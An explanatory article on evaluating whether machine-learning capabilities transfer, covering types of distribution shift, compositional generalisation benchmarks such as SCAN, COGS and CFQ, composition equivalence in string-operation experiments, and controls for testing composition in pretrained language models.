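# Testing whether AI capabilities transfer: new task combinations, shifted data, and replaced optimisers or architectures

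## What a claim of transfer says, and what can be changed to test it

A capability transfers if a model still has it on unfamiliar tasks or data, or if a second model has it after training by a different method. Developers usually measure a capability in-distribution, on test examples from the same distribution as the training data, which does not check for transfer. For decades, researchers in natural language processing got such examples by splitting one body of text at random, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). A high score on a random split shows that a model handles examples similar to its training data. Models with near-perfect scores on such tests have failed on longer sentences, other genres and new combinations of familiar words.

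*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well on new inputs but fail on new combinations of operations. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on random strings of six letters. Each input named several operations (sort the letters, keep only the vowels, return the most frequent letter), and the model had to output the string that results from applying them in order. The models got every training example right, and 90–100% of new strings under the sequences of operations they had trained on. Those scores don't establish that the models can compose operations in general. On sequences left out of the training data, models that had learned only from final answers did well in some cases and scored near zero in others. They failed where the sequence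 computed a function that no training sequence had computed. Most of their successes came from composition equivalence, where two different sequences compute the same function.

"Can compose operations" could mean any of the following:

- The model handles new combinations of operations that it knows one by one.
- It handles new data, such as words from real text where training used random letters.
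- Another model acquires the ability when a different optimisation algorithm trains it.
- Another model acquires it with a different architecture.
- The ability holds up although the training data were imperfect, with wrong answers among them, or with copies of the test items that would inflate the score.

Each reading needs its own experiment, and confirming one implies nothing about the others. The near-zero scores are evidence about the first reading only.

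### The training recipe

To keep the readings apart it helps to write down what produces a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, use a triple for this:

T = (A, θ₀, D)

Here A is the optimiser, θ₀ the initialised architecture, and D the training data in the order the model receives it. After t training steps, the parameters are θₜ = F(T, t). F is deterministic, so the same triple T always yields the same model, and any difference between two models at the same step must come from A, θ₀ or D. From here on, *training recipe* means the triple T.

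The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of data. It starts from the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Adam, for many years the default for language models, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to scale each parameter's step separately. Muon, a newer rule, treats a block of parameters as a matrix and makes the step the same size in all of that matrix's principal directions. The architecture is the network's layout, including the number of layers, their width and the kind of attention. The architecture and the starting values form one element of the triple because the starting values can't be specified without a layout.

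A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the starting values and the data order. A new seed therefore changes θ₀ and D without changing anything the experimenter set out to study. The spread of scores among runs that differ only in their seed is called the noise floor, and a difference between two recipes means little unless it exceeds that spread.

A score also depends on the test distribution, so a transfer test can change four things. It changes one and holds the other three fixed. Testing on new task combinations or new data changes the test distribution. Replacing the optimiser changes A, replacing the architecture changes θ₀, and repairing or corrupting the training set changes D.

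Holding the rest fixed takes some judgement. Zhang and colleagues compared six optimisers from identical starting values on an identical data stream, but they tuned the learning rate (the size of each step) separately for each one. This was sensible, because a single shared rate would have handicapped some of them, but it means they replaced the optimiser together with its best learning rate. Holding the rest fixed is harder when the architecture changes, because a network half as wide cannot reuse the same starting values. Zhang and colleagues also varied the optimiser in their architecture runs, so a failure in a mixed pair would not by itself have shown which change caused it.

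Their results give one reason for the separation. Their measure was how the model's prediction error varies across a body of validation text, that is, which passages it predicts well and which badly. After about 2,000 training steps, replacing Adam with any of the other five optimisers moved the error on all passages by almost the same amount, and so did moderate changes of architecture. Cutting the width from 768 to 64 broke the pattern. So did replacing general web text with academic papers or source code as training data, even with Adam and the starting values unchanged. The choice of data therefore changed which passages the models predicted relatively well, while the choice of optimiser mostly changed their overall error. The finding held in the worst of ten seeds and for models from 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters. The results don't show whether the same holds for a particular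 skill such as composing operations, and an error averaged over many tokens could hide the loss of a rare skill.

### How the data can change

Let x be an input and y its correct output, with p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. q can differ from p in several ways, all of which can be illustrated with chest X-rays. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its training set have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, provides the example of a changed relation between input and output.

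| Type of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) ≠ q(x) | p(y\|x) = q(y\|x) | The mix of X-ray findings changes; a given finding means pneumonia as often as before. |
| Label shift | p(y) ≠ q(y) | p(x\|y) = q(x\|y) | An outbreak makes pneumonia more common; the disease looks the same on an X-ray. |
| Concept shift (a change in the input-output relation) | p(y\|x) ≠ q(y\|x) | p(x) = q(x) | After 2020, doctors label a pattern COVID-19 that they used to label bacterial pneumonia. |

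Label shift is easy to underrate because the disease has not changed. But by Bayes' rule, q(y|x) = p(x|y)q(y)/q(x), so a new base rate changes the probability of pneumonia given the same X-ray. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else (the figures are invented). At a base rate of 0.1%, a patient with the shadow has a 0.8% probability of pneumonia. At a base rate of 5%, the probability is about 30%. A detector that learned the lower probability will miss many cases in January, even though it detects the shadow as well as it did in August.

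Real data often mix these types. Hupkes and colleagues call it a full shift when p(x) and p(y|x) both change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists another type, sub-population shift, in which the data come from the same groups but in different proportions. For example, most patients might come from one hospital in the training data and from another when the model is in use.

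The names vary between papers more than the symbols do, so the formula is the better guide when comparing two papers. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which is concept shift in the table above. Medical papers often call a change in p(y) "prevalence shift" or "prior probability shift", and Lipton and colleagues note that it is also called "target shift".

Whether a failure reflects a flaw in the model also depends on the type of shift. The string experiment is a covariate shift because the input names the operations, a fixed rule determines the right answer from the input, and only the frequency of the sequences differs between training and test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the covariate shift assumption holds whenever the input determines the label. A model could therefore, in principle, pass such a test. That isn't true under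 concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If a model sees only the phrase, and is trained on labels from one kind of review and tested on labels from the other, neither the input nor the training data indicates the right answer. The usual remedy is to add the missing information to the input, such as the product category, which turns the problem into a covariate shift or removes the shift altogether.

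### The GenBench taxonomy

Shift type is one of five axes in GenBench, a taxonomy that Hupkes and colleagues built from a review of 449 language processing papers containing 619 experiments. They propose that researchers publish a filled-in card with each new test. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) includes a card for a translation test built from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. The card's entries are in the last column.

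| Axis | What it records | Values | Europarl test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why anyone runs the test | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | Intrinsic and practical |
| Generalisation type | What the model has to generalise over | Compositional, structural, tasks, languages, domains, robustness | Compositional |
| Shift type | Which part of the distribution changes | Covariate, label (in the sense of concept shift), full, assumed, multiple | Covariate |
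| Shift source | Where the two sets of data come from | Naturally occurring, partitioned natural, generated shift, fully generated | Partitioned natural |
| Shift locus | Between which stages the change falls | Train–test, finetune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple | Train–test |

A study with a cognitive motivation tests whether the model generalises as people do, and one with an intrinsic motivation tests whether it learned the task in the intended way. Robustness here means ignoring accidental cues in the training data. The locus matters because most language models are trained in at least two stages, a long pretraining on general text and a shorter finetuning on a specific task. A test can be new relative to the finetuning data even though pretraining already covered it.

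"Assumed" is the value to watch for in published work, because it marks studies that claim to test generalisation without checking, or arguing from earlier research, that the test data differ from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues found this category growing. They suspect the cause is that training corpora are large and often private, which makes the comparison hard or impossible. They also found that more than a fifth of the practically motivated studies relied on artificially split or fully generated data, so it is unclear how well those results apply in practice.

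All five axes describe the purpose of the test or its data. None covers a change of optimiser, and comparisons between architectures fall under the train–test locus, with no separate category. The card needs an extra line for questions about A and θ₀.

### Natural and targeted shift

The source axis ranks tests by how much the experimenter controls. With a naturally occurring shift, the two data sets already exist and the experimenter doesn't choose how they differ. They may come from different hospitals, years or populations, for example. With partitioned natural data, the experimenter takes one existing corpus and chooses which examples go into training and which into the test. With a generated shift, one data set is natural and the other is made for the purpose. In a fully generated test, such as the string experiment, the experimenter makes both data sets.

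Here, *natural shift* means a shift that arises from how people collect data in the world, with many features changing at once. In a *targeted shift*, the experimenter sets out to change one chosen feature and hold the rest fixed. Natural shift resembles what a model will meet in use, but when accuracy drops, it is hard to tell which of the many changes caused the drop. Targeted shift can identify the cause, but the change it tests may never occur outside the laboratory.

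Partitioned data fall in between. Moisio and colleagues divided real sentences so that individual words and grammatical relations were about equally frequent in training and test, but the test contained new pairings of words. This is a targeted shift, though every sentence is natural. Word frequency was only partly controlled, because the calculation left out the 200 most frequent words and the rarest ones.

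"Targeted" is not a settled term. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) contrasts natural shifts with "synthetic" ones, and *Control+Shift* (2024) uses the term "controllable" shifts. The boundary between categories also varies with the terms used. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if nobody has altered the images, so they count ImageNet-A as natural, even though its makers selected its real photographs because a particular classifier got them wrong. Under a definition based on how the difference arose, ImageNet-A would hardly be natural, but it would not quite be targeted either, because selecting for errors does not isolate any one feature.

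Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and measured effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or blur, at best weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. Researchers who test only one kind of shift should therefore name it when they claim robustness.

### Writing the claim down

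Before running an experiment, the experimenter can write the claim in four lines: the capability, what changes, what stays fixed, and the score that would refute the claim. The table does this for the two experiments above. The refuting score in the first column is a suggestion, set at the lower end of the models' scores on new strings under familiar sequences. The score in the second column follows the agreement threshold that Zhang and colleagues use.

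| | Composing string operations | Replacing Adam with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A transformer trained only on final answers applies known operations in the order given. | The model finds the same passages of web text relatively hard or easy. |
| What changes | The test distribution: sequences that compute a function no training sequence computes. | The optimiser, with its learning rate tuned afresh. |
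| What stays fixed | Optimiser, architecture, training data; the distribution of the strings; how often each operation appears in each position. | Starting values, training data and their order, validation text. |
| Refuting score | Mean exact-match accuracy below 90% over five seeds. | Agreement below 0.95 after 2,000 steps in any of ten seeds. |

The result can depend on the wording of each line. The second line of the first claim says "functions absent from training", and the model scores near zero. If it had said "sequences absent from training", which is how most benchmarks define an unseen combination, the same kind of model would have scored between 70% and 100% in several of the set-ups that Pruthi and colleagues tried. The first line matters as much. Models that also trained on the intermediate results stayed near perfect on new sequences of the same length, so the same experiments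 would have both confirmed and refuted a claim about "transformers" in general.

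## Building a test of new combinations of known parts

A test of compositional generalisation measures whether a model succeeds on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. The results are easiest to interpret with a small model trained from scratch, because the experimenter knows everything the model has seen. A *module* is one of the basic functions that the task combines, such as sorting letters.

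1. Choose the modules. Pruthi and colleagues used sets of six, all simple enough for a three-layer transformer, so that a failure on a combination would not just mean that one module was too hard for the network.
2. List every combination. Six modules used once each give 720 sequences of length six and 30 of length two. Larger sets grow quickly. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, built five-step sequences from 20 functions plus an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. That allows 21⁵ sequences, about four million.
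3. Hold some combinations out of training. A random 80/20 split of the 720 leaves 576 for training and 144 for the test.
4. Confirm that the model can learn every module alone, by testing each one on new inputs. Otherwise a failure on "sort, then shift" may only mean that the model cannot shift.
5. Train on the remaining combinations until the model gets them right, and check that it also gets them right on new inputs. Repeat with several seeds; five is common in this literature.
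6. Score only the held-out combinations. If the model trained on 2,000 of 3,125 combinations and the average covers all 3,125, pure memorisation earns 64%.

Learning the modules one at a time is necessary but not sufficient for combining them. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on only one function at a time could not chain them. The rest of the training recipe stays fixed, because a different optimiser, or reinforcement learning on composed tasks, might change the score.

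Most of the difficulty is in the third step, choosing which combinations to hold out. There are many ways to do this, and the choice can change the result from total failure to near-perfect success.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" and "walk around left", each with one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, in 180 configurations. When commands were held out at random, the best configuration got 99.8% of the new commands right. In another split, held out by rule, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, together with all the composed commands for other verbs, and tested on composed commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. When "turn left" took the place of "jump" in this split, the score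 was 90.3%.

The gap between the two verbs comes from the training outputs. The action for "turn left" also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, so the training data showed how it combines with other actions even though the words "turn left" never appeared in a longer command. The action for "jump" occurred only on its own. A test that holds out combinations of a word can therefore still leave combinations of its action in the training data. Accuracy on the remaining composed "jump" commands rose from 38.3% with 8 such commands in training to 88.4% with 32.

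Lake and Baroni also trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones. The best network scored 20.8%, or 60.2% when given the correct output length. Much of the failure therefore came from stopping at the wrong point, which is worth measuring separately from composition in any test with longer outputs. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued in reply that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

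*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. Models translate each sentence into a logical formula, and the training data contain 21 kinds of deliberate gap. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Scores on the gaps had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across five seeds, compared with almost none on ordinary test sentences. The models had some success with a familiar word in a familiar structure, but scored at or near zero when the structure itself was new, as with deeper nesting. Raising the number of example sentences per word from one to 100 helped only with familiar structures. An overall COGS score therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar structures.

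Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced hand-picked gaps with a measurement. Their data set, CFQ, pairs 239,357 questions, many of them about films, with database queries. The *atoms* are the rules that generate a question and its query, and the *compounds* are the ways in which those rules combine. A good split has atoms that are equally frequent in training and test, and compounds that are not. To measure both, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

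C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

D = 1 − C_α(P‖Q)

Here pₖ is the frequency of item k in training and qₖ is its frequency in the test. The divergence D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no item in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes compound divergence depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose a compound makes up 10% of the test and 0.1% of the training set. With α = 0.5, it adds only 10% as much to C as it would if it also made up 10% of the training set. With α = 0.1, it adds 63% as much.

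An algorithm then assigns questions to the two sets one at a time, picking whichever keeps both divergences closest to their targets. The hardest splits have an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Across splits of varying difficulty, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in sentence length accounted for only 11–22%.

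| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Score without the gap | Score on the new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | Outputs of 24–48 actions | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | Composed commands with "turn left" | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| SCAN, "jump" | Composed commands with "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| COGS | 21 kinds of gap | 96–99% | 16–35% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | Compounds rare or absent in training | 97–99% | 15–19% |

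The SCAN rows give the best configuration for each split, and the other rows the range over three architectures.

Keysers and colleagues advise tuning settings such as the learning rate on a random split, because tuning on data with the same gaps as the test would leak information about the test into the model. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) does this by replacing CFQ's own validation sets with a random fifth of the training data. Kim and Linzen worry that a split with high compound divergence may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A low score is easier to explain on COGS, which makes it clear what is new, than on CFQ, which lets the experimenter set how much is new.

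Moisio and colleagues applied the same formulas to their Europarl translation test, with word pairings as the compounds. Between splits with a compound divergence of 0.1 and 1.0, the score for translation into German fell from 54.2 to 50.1, and into Finnish from 50.5 to 48.3. These drops are far smaller than the one on CFQ. One likely reason is that their metric gives credit for partly correct translations. Another is that they excluded pairings with very common or rare words from the calculation, so the test sentences also contain familiar pairings. Most pairings in natural text are rare, so even a random split had a compound divergence of about 0.5. This makes it a poor baseline, so Moisio and colleagues compare against the low-divergence split instead. They found no difference in sentence length that could explain the drop, but they do not claim to have shown that the split measures compositional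 ability.

These scores describe small networks from 2017 to 2023, and later work has changed how to interpret them. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the notation for COGS's formulas strongly affect performance, so a low score may partly reflect those details. Scores can also depend on whether the model produces intermediate results before it answers. Ramesh and colleagues compared a *direct model*, which trains only on final answers, with a *step-by-step model*, which trains on the intermediate results as well. The modules in this experiment were bijections, fixed tables that replace each symbol with a different one. After training on about 100 five-step sequences, the step-by-step model handled nearly all of the 3,125 possible ones, while the direct model failed even after training on 2,000.

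They attribute the difference to the number of passes through the network. A step-by-step model can apply one function per pass, but a direct model has to apply all five in successive layers of a single pass, so it may need a copy of each function at several depths. They prove that a network able to do this exists, but training did not produce one.

### Different sequences, same function

In other experiments, direct models do well on unseen combinations, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute mainly to composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent on a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. All the sequences equivalent to F form its equivalence class. For example, "sort, then return the most frequent letter" and "return the most frequent letter, then sort" always give the same result, so a model trained on one can answer the other without composing anything.

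The *shared-equivalence share* measures how much of a test is open to this:

δ = (test sequences whose class also contains a training sequence) / (all test sequences)

SCAN has such overlaps too. "Walk twice" and "walk and walk" call for the same actions. Keysers and colleagues found that every output pattern in a random split's test set also occurs in training, if verbs and directions count as interchangeable. It is unknown how much of the 99.8% this explains.

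To separate the two explanations, Pruthi and colleagues built two sets of modules. The *uniform set* has six random bijections on the alphabet. Chaining them in different orders almost always gives different substitutions, and a check on 1,000 random strings found no duplicates. The *diverse set* has six string operations: sort, keep the vowels, return the most frequent letter, move each letter one place along the alphabet, join two strings, and list the distinct letters of two strings. Many different chains of these operations give the same result, some for every string and some only for certain strings.

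On the uniform set, direct models scored 0% on held-out sequences of every length from two to six, averaged over five seeds. Adding an identity module, a common way to pad sequences to equal length, raised the scores to near 100%, because almost every held-out sequence then computed the same function as a sequence in training. The position of the identity makes no difference, so the 5,040 arrangements of six bijections and one identity compute only 720 functions, with seven versions of each. In a random 80/20 split, a held-out sequence has on average 4.8 of its six other versions in training, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 16,000. Pruthi and colleagues found that direct models needed four or five versions of a function in training to get the remaining ones right.

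They varied the sharing directly on the diverse set, using sequences of length six. Accuracy was 0.4% with no sharing, 10% when half the test sequences shared a class with training sequences, 45% at 70% sharing, and roughly 80% at full sharing. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3-1B, a small pretrained model from Google, followed the same trend. Accuracy stayed below 100% at full sharing because some equivalences hold only for some strings and small classes provide few training examples.

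The equivalence classes in this experiment are estimates. Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings, linked two sequences if their outputs matched often enough, and treated each connected group as a class. The threshold for "often enough" has a large effect on a split that supposedly shares nothing:

| Share of strings on which outputs must match | Accuracy at nominally 0% sharing | Accuracy at 100% sharing |
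|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the strictest threshold, two sequences that agree on 90% of strings count as different functions. The test then contains near-copies of training sequences, and the model gets credit for them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use the 1% threshold. (Their running text gives 1% and 85% where their table has 4% and 84%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

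The low threshold can also put two sequences that never agree with each other in the same class, because each occasionally agrees with a third. The 720 sequences of length six formed only 14 classes. Sequences in some of these classes tend to end the same way, so holding out a whole class may remove certain pairs of neighbouring modules from training, which can lower accuracy for a different reason. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check for that. The 0% on random bijections is stronger evidence, because that split was random and no two sequences were equivalent.

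Suppose a test has ten held-out combinations, four of which share an equivalence class with a training example. The model scores 80% on those four and 2% on the other six. Its overall score is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 2% ≈ 33%, which looks like a partial ability to compose, although the model solved almost nothing new. Finding the equivalence classes before training and reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem. The search for equivalent examples should also cover the single-module examples from step 4, because "sort, then return the most frequent letter" computes the same function as "return the most frequent letter" alone.

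Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on combinations that compute new functions, but an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that this is too broad. Ramesh and colleagues trained a direct model on pairs made up of one of 25 bijections, which change the symbols in a string, and one of 25 permutations, which rearrange them. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, the model handled all of them, whereas memorisation would have given at most 40%. Composition equivalence can't explain this, because no two pairs compute the same function. You can identify a pair's bijection from its output on strings of identical symbols, and then its permutation from its output on a string of different symbols. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the model succeeded because the two kinds of function act on separate features of the input. Direct models can evidently compose some modules,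 so a near-zero score applies only to the set of modules in the test.

Equivalences also affect step-by-step models, though less visibly. On the diverse set, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the uniform set, where no such shortcut exists, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain was. A test of a step-by-step model should therefore score the intermediate results too.

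### Modules in unfamiliar positions

Even a held-out sequence that computes a new function may have low *module coverage*, meaning that its modules rarely or never appeared in training in the same positions and next to the same neighbours. If "sort" always came first in training but comes last in the test, the model may fail only because it associates "sort" with the first position.

Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as the test favours things that were rare in training. For sequences of length k, let pⱼ(m) be the share of training sequences with module m in position j, and qⱼ(m) the share of test sequences. Let p(m, m′) and q(m, m′) be the shares of neighbouring pairs. Then:

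D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ Σₘ qⱼ(m) ln[qⱼ(m) / pⱼ(m)]

D_pair = Σ q(m, m′) ln[q(m, m′) / p(m, m′)], summed over all pairs

Three modules, A, B and C, can be arranged in six orders if each is used once. A model trains on ABC, ACB, BCA and CAB, and is tested on BAC and CBA.

| Position | Training shares of A, B, C | Test shares of A, B, C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, ½, ½ | ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = 0.69 |
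| 2 | ¼, ¼, ½ | ½, ½, 0 | ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = 0.69 |
| 3 | ¼, ½, ¼ | ½, 0, ½ | ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = 0.69 |

Averaging over the three positions gives D_pos = 0.69. In every position, the test uses only the modules that were less common there in training.

A split can balance positions and still have different neighbouring pairs in training and test. If the model trains on ABC, BCA and CAB and the test is ACB, BAC and CBA, every module appears equally often in every position in both sets, so D_pos is 0. But training contains only the neighbouring pairs AB, BC and CA, and the test only AC, CB and BA. D_pair is then infinite, as it is whenever the test contains a pair that training lacks. It is best to list missing pairs and positions separately, since an infinite value doesn't show how many there are.

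Pruthi and colleagues varied coverage by giving half the modules at each position a higher sampling weight in training and the other half a higher weight in the test. At the strongest setting, the favoured modules had 220 times the weight of the rest. As D_pos rose, accuracy fell steadily on both sets of modules for both direct and step-by-step models, except that direct models on the uniform set started with no accuracy unless an identity module was present. Step-by-step models that encode absolute positions lost more accuracy than those that encode relative distances, particularly on the uniform set. Shifts in neighbouring pairs reduced accuracy more on the diverse set than on the uniform set, where they had little effect until some pairs were missing altogether.

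Skewed sampling also repeats the same sequences more often. At the strongest setting, the 360 training sequences included only 50 distinct ones, so a model may fail because it has seen less variety. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained control models on equally few distinct sequences without a coverage shift. Lack of variety caused part of the fall on the diverse set, although coverage still had a clear effect. Coverage explained nearly all of the fall on the uniform set.

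Coverage also matters for tests with longer or shorter sequences. Step-by-step models that were near perfect at their training length did much worse at lengths further from it. But when identity modules are used as padding, changing the length also changes which modules appear in which positions. Both divergences rose with distance from the training length, so a drop in performance on such a test is weak evidence of a problem with length itself.

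Fixing poor coverage can take more data than expected. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, each function appeared in a fixed position in most of the training data. Ten composed sequences in the usual order were enough for the step-by-step model to generalise to others in that order, but a hundred sequences with functions out of their usual positions gave only limited success on other rearranged sequences.

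### Equivalent programs in LiveCodeBench

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for composition equivalence in real code, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from problems on programming-contest websites. One of its tasks is to predict a program's output. The benchmark includes several solutions to the same problem, which form a natural equivalence class because they compute the same function in different ways.

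One experiment tested Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on nine problems with six solutions each. The model was fine-tuned on three versions of the training data, each with the same number of examples. The first contained no solutions to the nine problems, the second contained four solutions to each of five problems, and the third contained four solutions to each of the nine. Accuracy on the held-out solutions rose substantially as the training data covered more problems, but accuracy on problems with no solutions in training improved only minimally. The result held when random strings replaced the function names, so the model was not simply matching names to outputs.

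Performance on a few problems improved even without a solution in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that other programs in that data may have had a similar structure under a different name. They also assume that Llama's pretraining did not include output prediction, citing the model's score before fine-tuning as evidence. That score can't rule out that pretraining included the solutions themselves, which come from public websites.

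The evidence here is weaker than for the string experiments. Two solutions to a problem may use entirely different libraries, and nobody controlled program length or the order and coverage of operations, so Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that composition equivalence is the only cause of the gains. All their controlled results concern modules applied one after another, and they leave open whether the same two factors matter as much for nested or branching combinations.

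## Testing composition in pretrained language models

Unlike small models trained from scratch, pretrained language models are trained on much of the public web, and developers rarely publish the training data, so a combination that looks new may already be in it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem "combination leakage". It can happen even when none of the test items were in the training data. For example, a model trained on thousands of programs that sort a list and then remove duplicates has an advantage on that combination, whatever list the test uses.

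### Ways to make a combination unfamiliar

An experimenter can invent functions and give them meaningless names, but the combination may still be familiar to the model. If "blick" sorts a list and "dax" removes duplicates, the model only has to learn two new words for a combination it already knows. Random substitution tables are safer because nobody has written about them, but results on them may not carry over to real tasks. The model also has to learn the definitions, and if they are in the prompt, the test partly measures how well it follows long instructions.

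Experimenters can regain some control by fine-tuning a model on the parts and testing it on the combinations, because they know what the fine-tuning data contain. This can't remove what the model learned in pretraining, so they should also run the test on the original model as a baseline. A gain over the baseline may still come from learning the answer format, or from composition equivalence between training and test sequences.

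Lengthening a familiar type of problem produces test items that are unlikely to exist anywhere in that exact form. But a longer problem usually needs a longer answer, often involves larger numbers, and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Xu and colleagues show the model a complete data set, without splitting it, and ask for a program that generates it. Each input is a string of four letters, each letter has two possible values, and the output is a 4×4 grid of dots and stars in which each letter controls four cells. The model sees all 16 examples. If its program captures the structure, it maps each letter to its four cells; otherwise it can only list the 16 grids.

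The score depends on the size of the program's lookup table. A fully compositional program needs 40 entries: eight letter values, each with one input and four cells. Listing every example needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each grid that the program gets wrong adds another 20. If L is the total, the score is

C = 100 × (320 − L) / 280, limited to the range 0 to 100.

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on four arrangements of the cells. These are the average scores for four of the models:

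| Model | Each letter controls a row | A 2×2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four arrangements are equally compositional, but Xu and colleagues suspect that rows are easiest because the model receives the grid as text, line by line. Even shuffling which letter controls which row reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5.

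A program can be correct and still score low. In the column arrangement, o3-mini's programs got only 0.07 of the 16 grids wrong on average, but scored 27.3 because they were far longer than necessary. The method therefore measures whether a model writes down a compact rule, not whether it can apply one. In a separate test, models saw eight of the examples and had to produce the grids for unseen inputs. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% right in the block arrangement, where its rule score was 1.9. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated.

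When the prompt stated the rule in words, the four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote a correct program at least 98% of the time, so poor programming does not explain these models' low scores. The scoring relies on hand-written heuristics to extract the lookup table from each program, which makes it hard to use on more complex tasks.

### Separating composition from other failures

Suppose a model does each step of a five-step problem correctly 95% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. It then gets the whole problem right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Errors on the individual steps explain the entire gap between the two scores, so the gap is not evidence that the model has trouble composing the steps.

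| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The model's score on the composed problems should therefore be compared with the product of the step accuracies. With 95% accuracy at each of five steps, the product is about 77%, so a score of 40% would indicate an additional difficulty, while 76% would not. The product is only a guide, because errors may not be independent. The overall accuracy can be as high as 95% if all the errors fall on the same problems, or as low as 75% if no two do. The product is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the 95% comes from 100 test items, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, and a change of one standard error in either direction moves the five-step prediction to about 70% or 86%.

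Any composition test on a pretrained model needs four controls:

- **Test each part alone, on the inputs it will receive in the combination.** He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, construct an extreme case. A model inserts the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order, and makes a mistake only on the last one. It is right on 95% of the single insertions but fails on the full sequence every time.
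- **Allow enough output.** The tester should estimate the length of a correct answer in advance, and count how many answers hit the limit. An answer that the limit cuts off is not a reasoning error.
- **Check that every item has a solution.** For puzzles and generated problems, a conventional solver can do this.
- **Score the steps and the final answer separately.** A wrong final answer could come from one slip in arithmetic or from the wrong plan, and a right one could come from a shortcut.

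The last control can interfere with the test. He et al. found in preliminary experiments that requiring intermediate results in a fixed format lowered final accuracy, so they scored only final answers. One solution is to score the steps in a separate run. Another, which they suggest for future work, is to have a second model read the free-form reasoning.

### Training on parts or on combinations

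He et al. tested whether practising single operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one, teaches a model to combine them. In the combined tasks, the model had to carry out a sequence of operations, each working on the result of the previous one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

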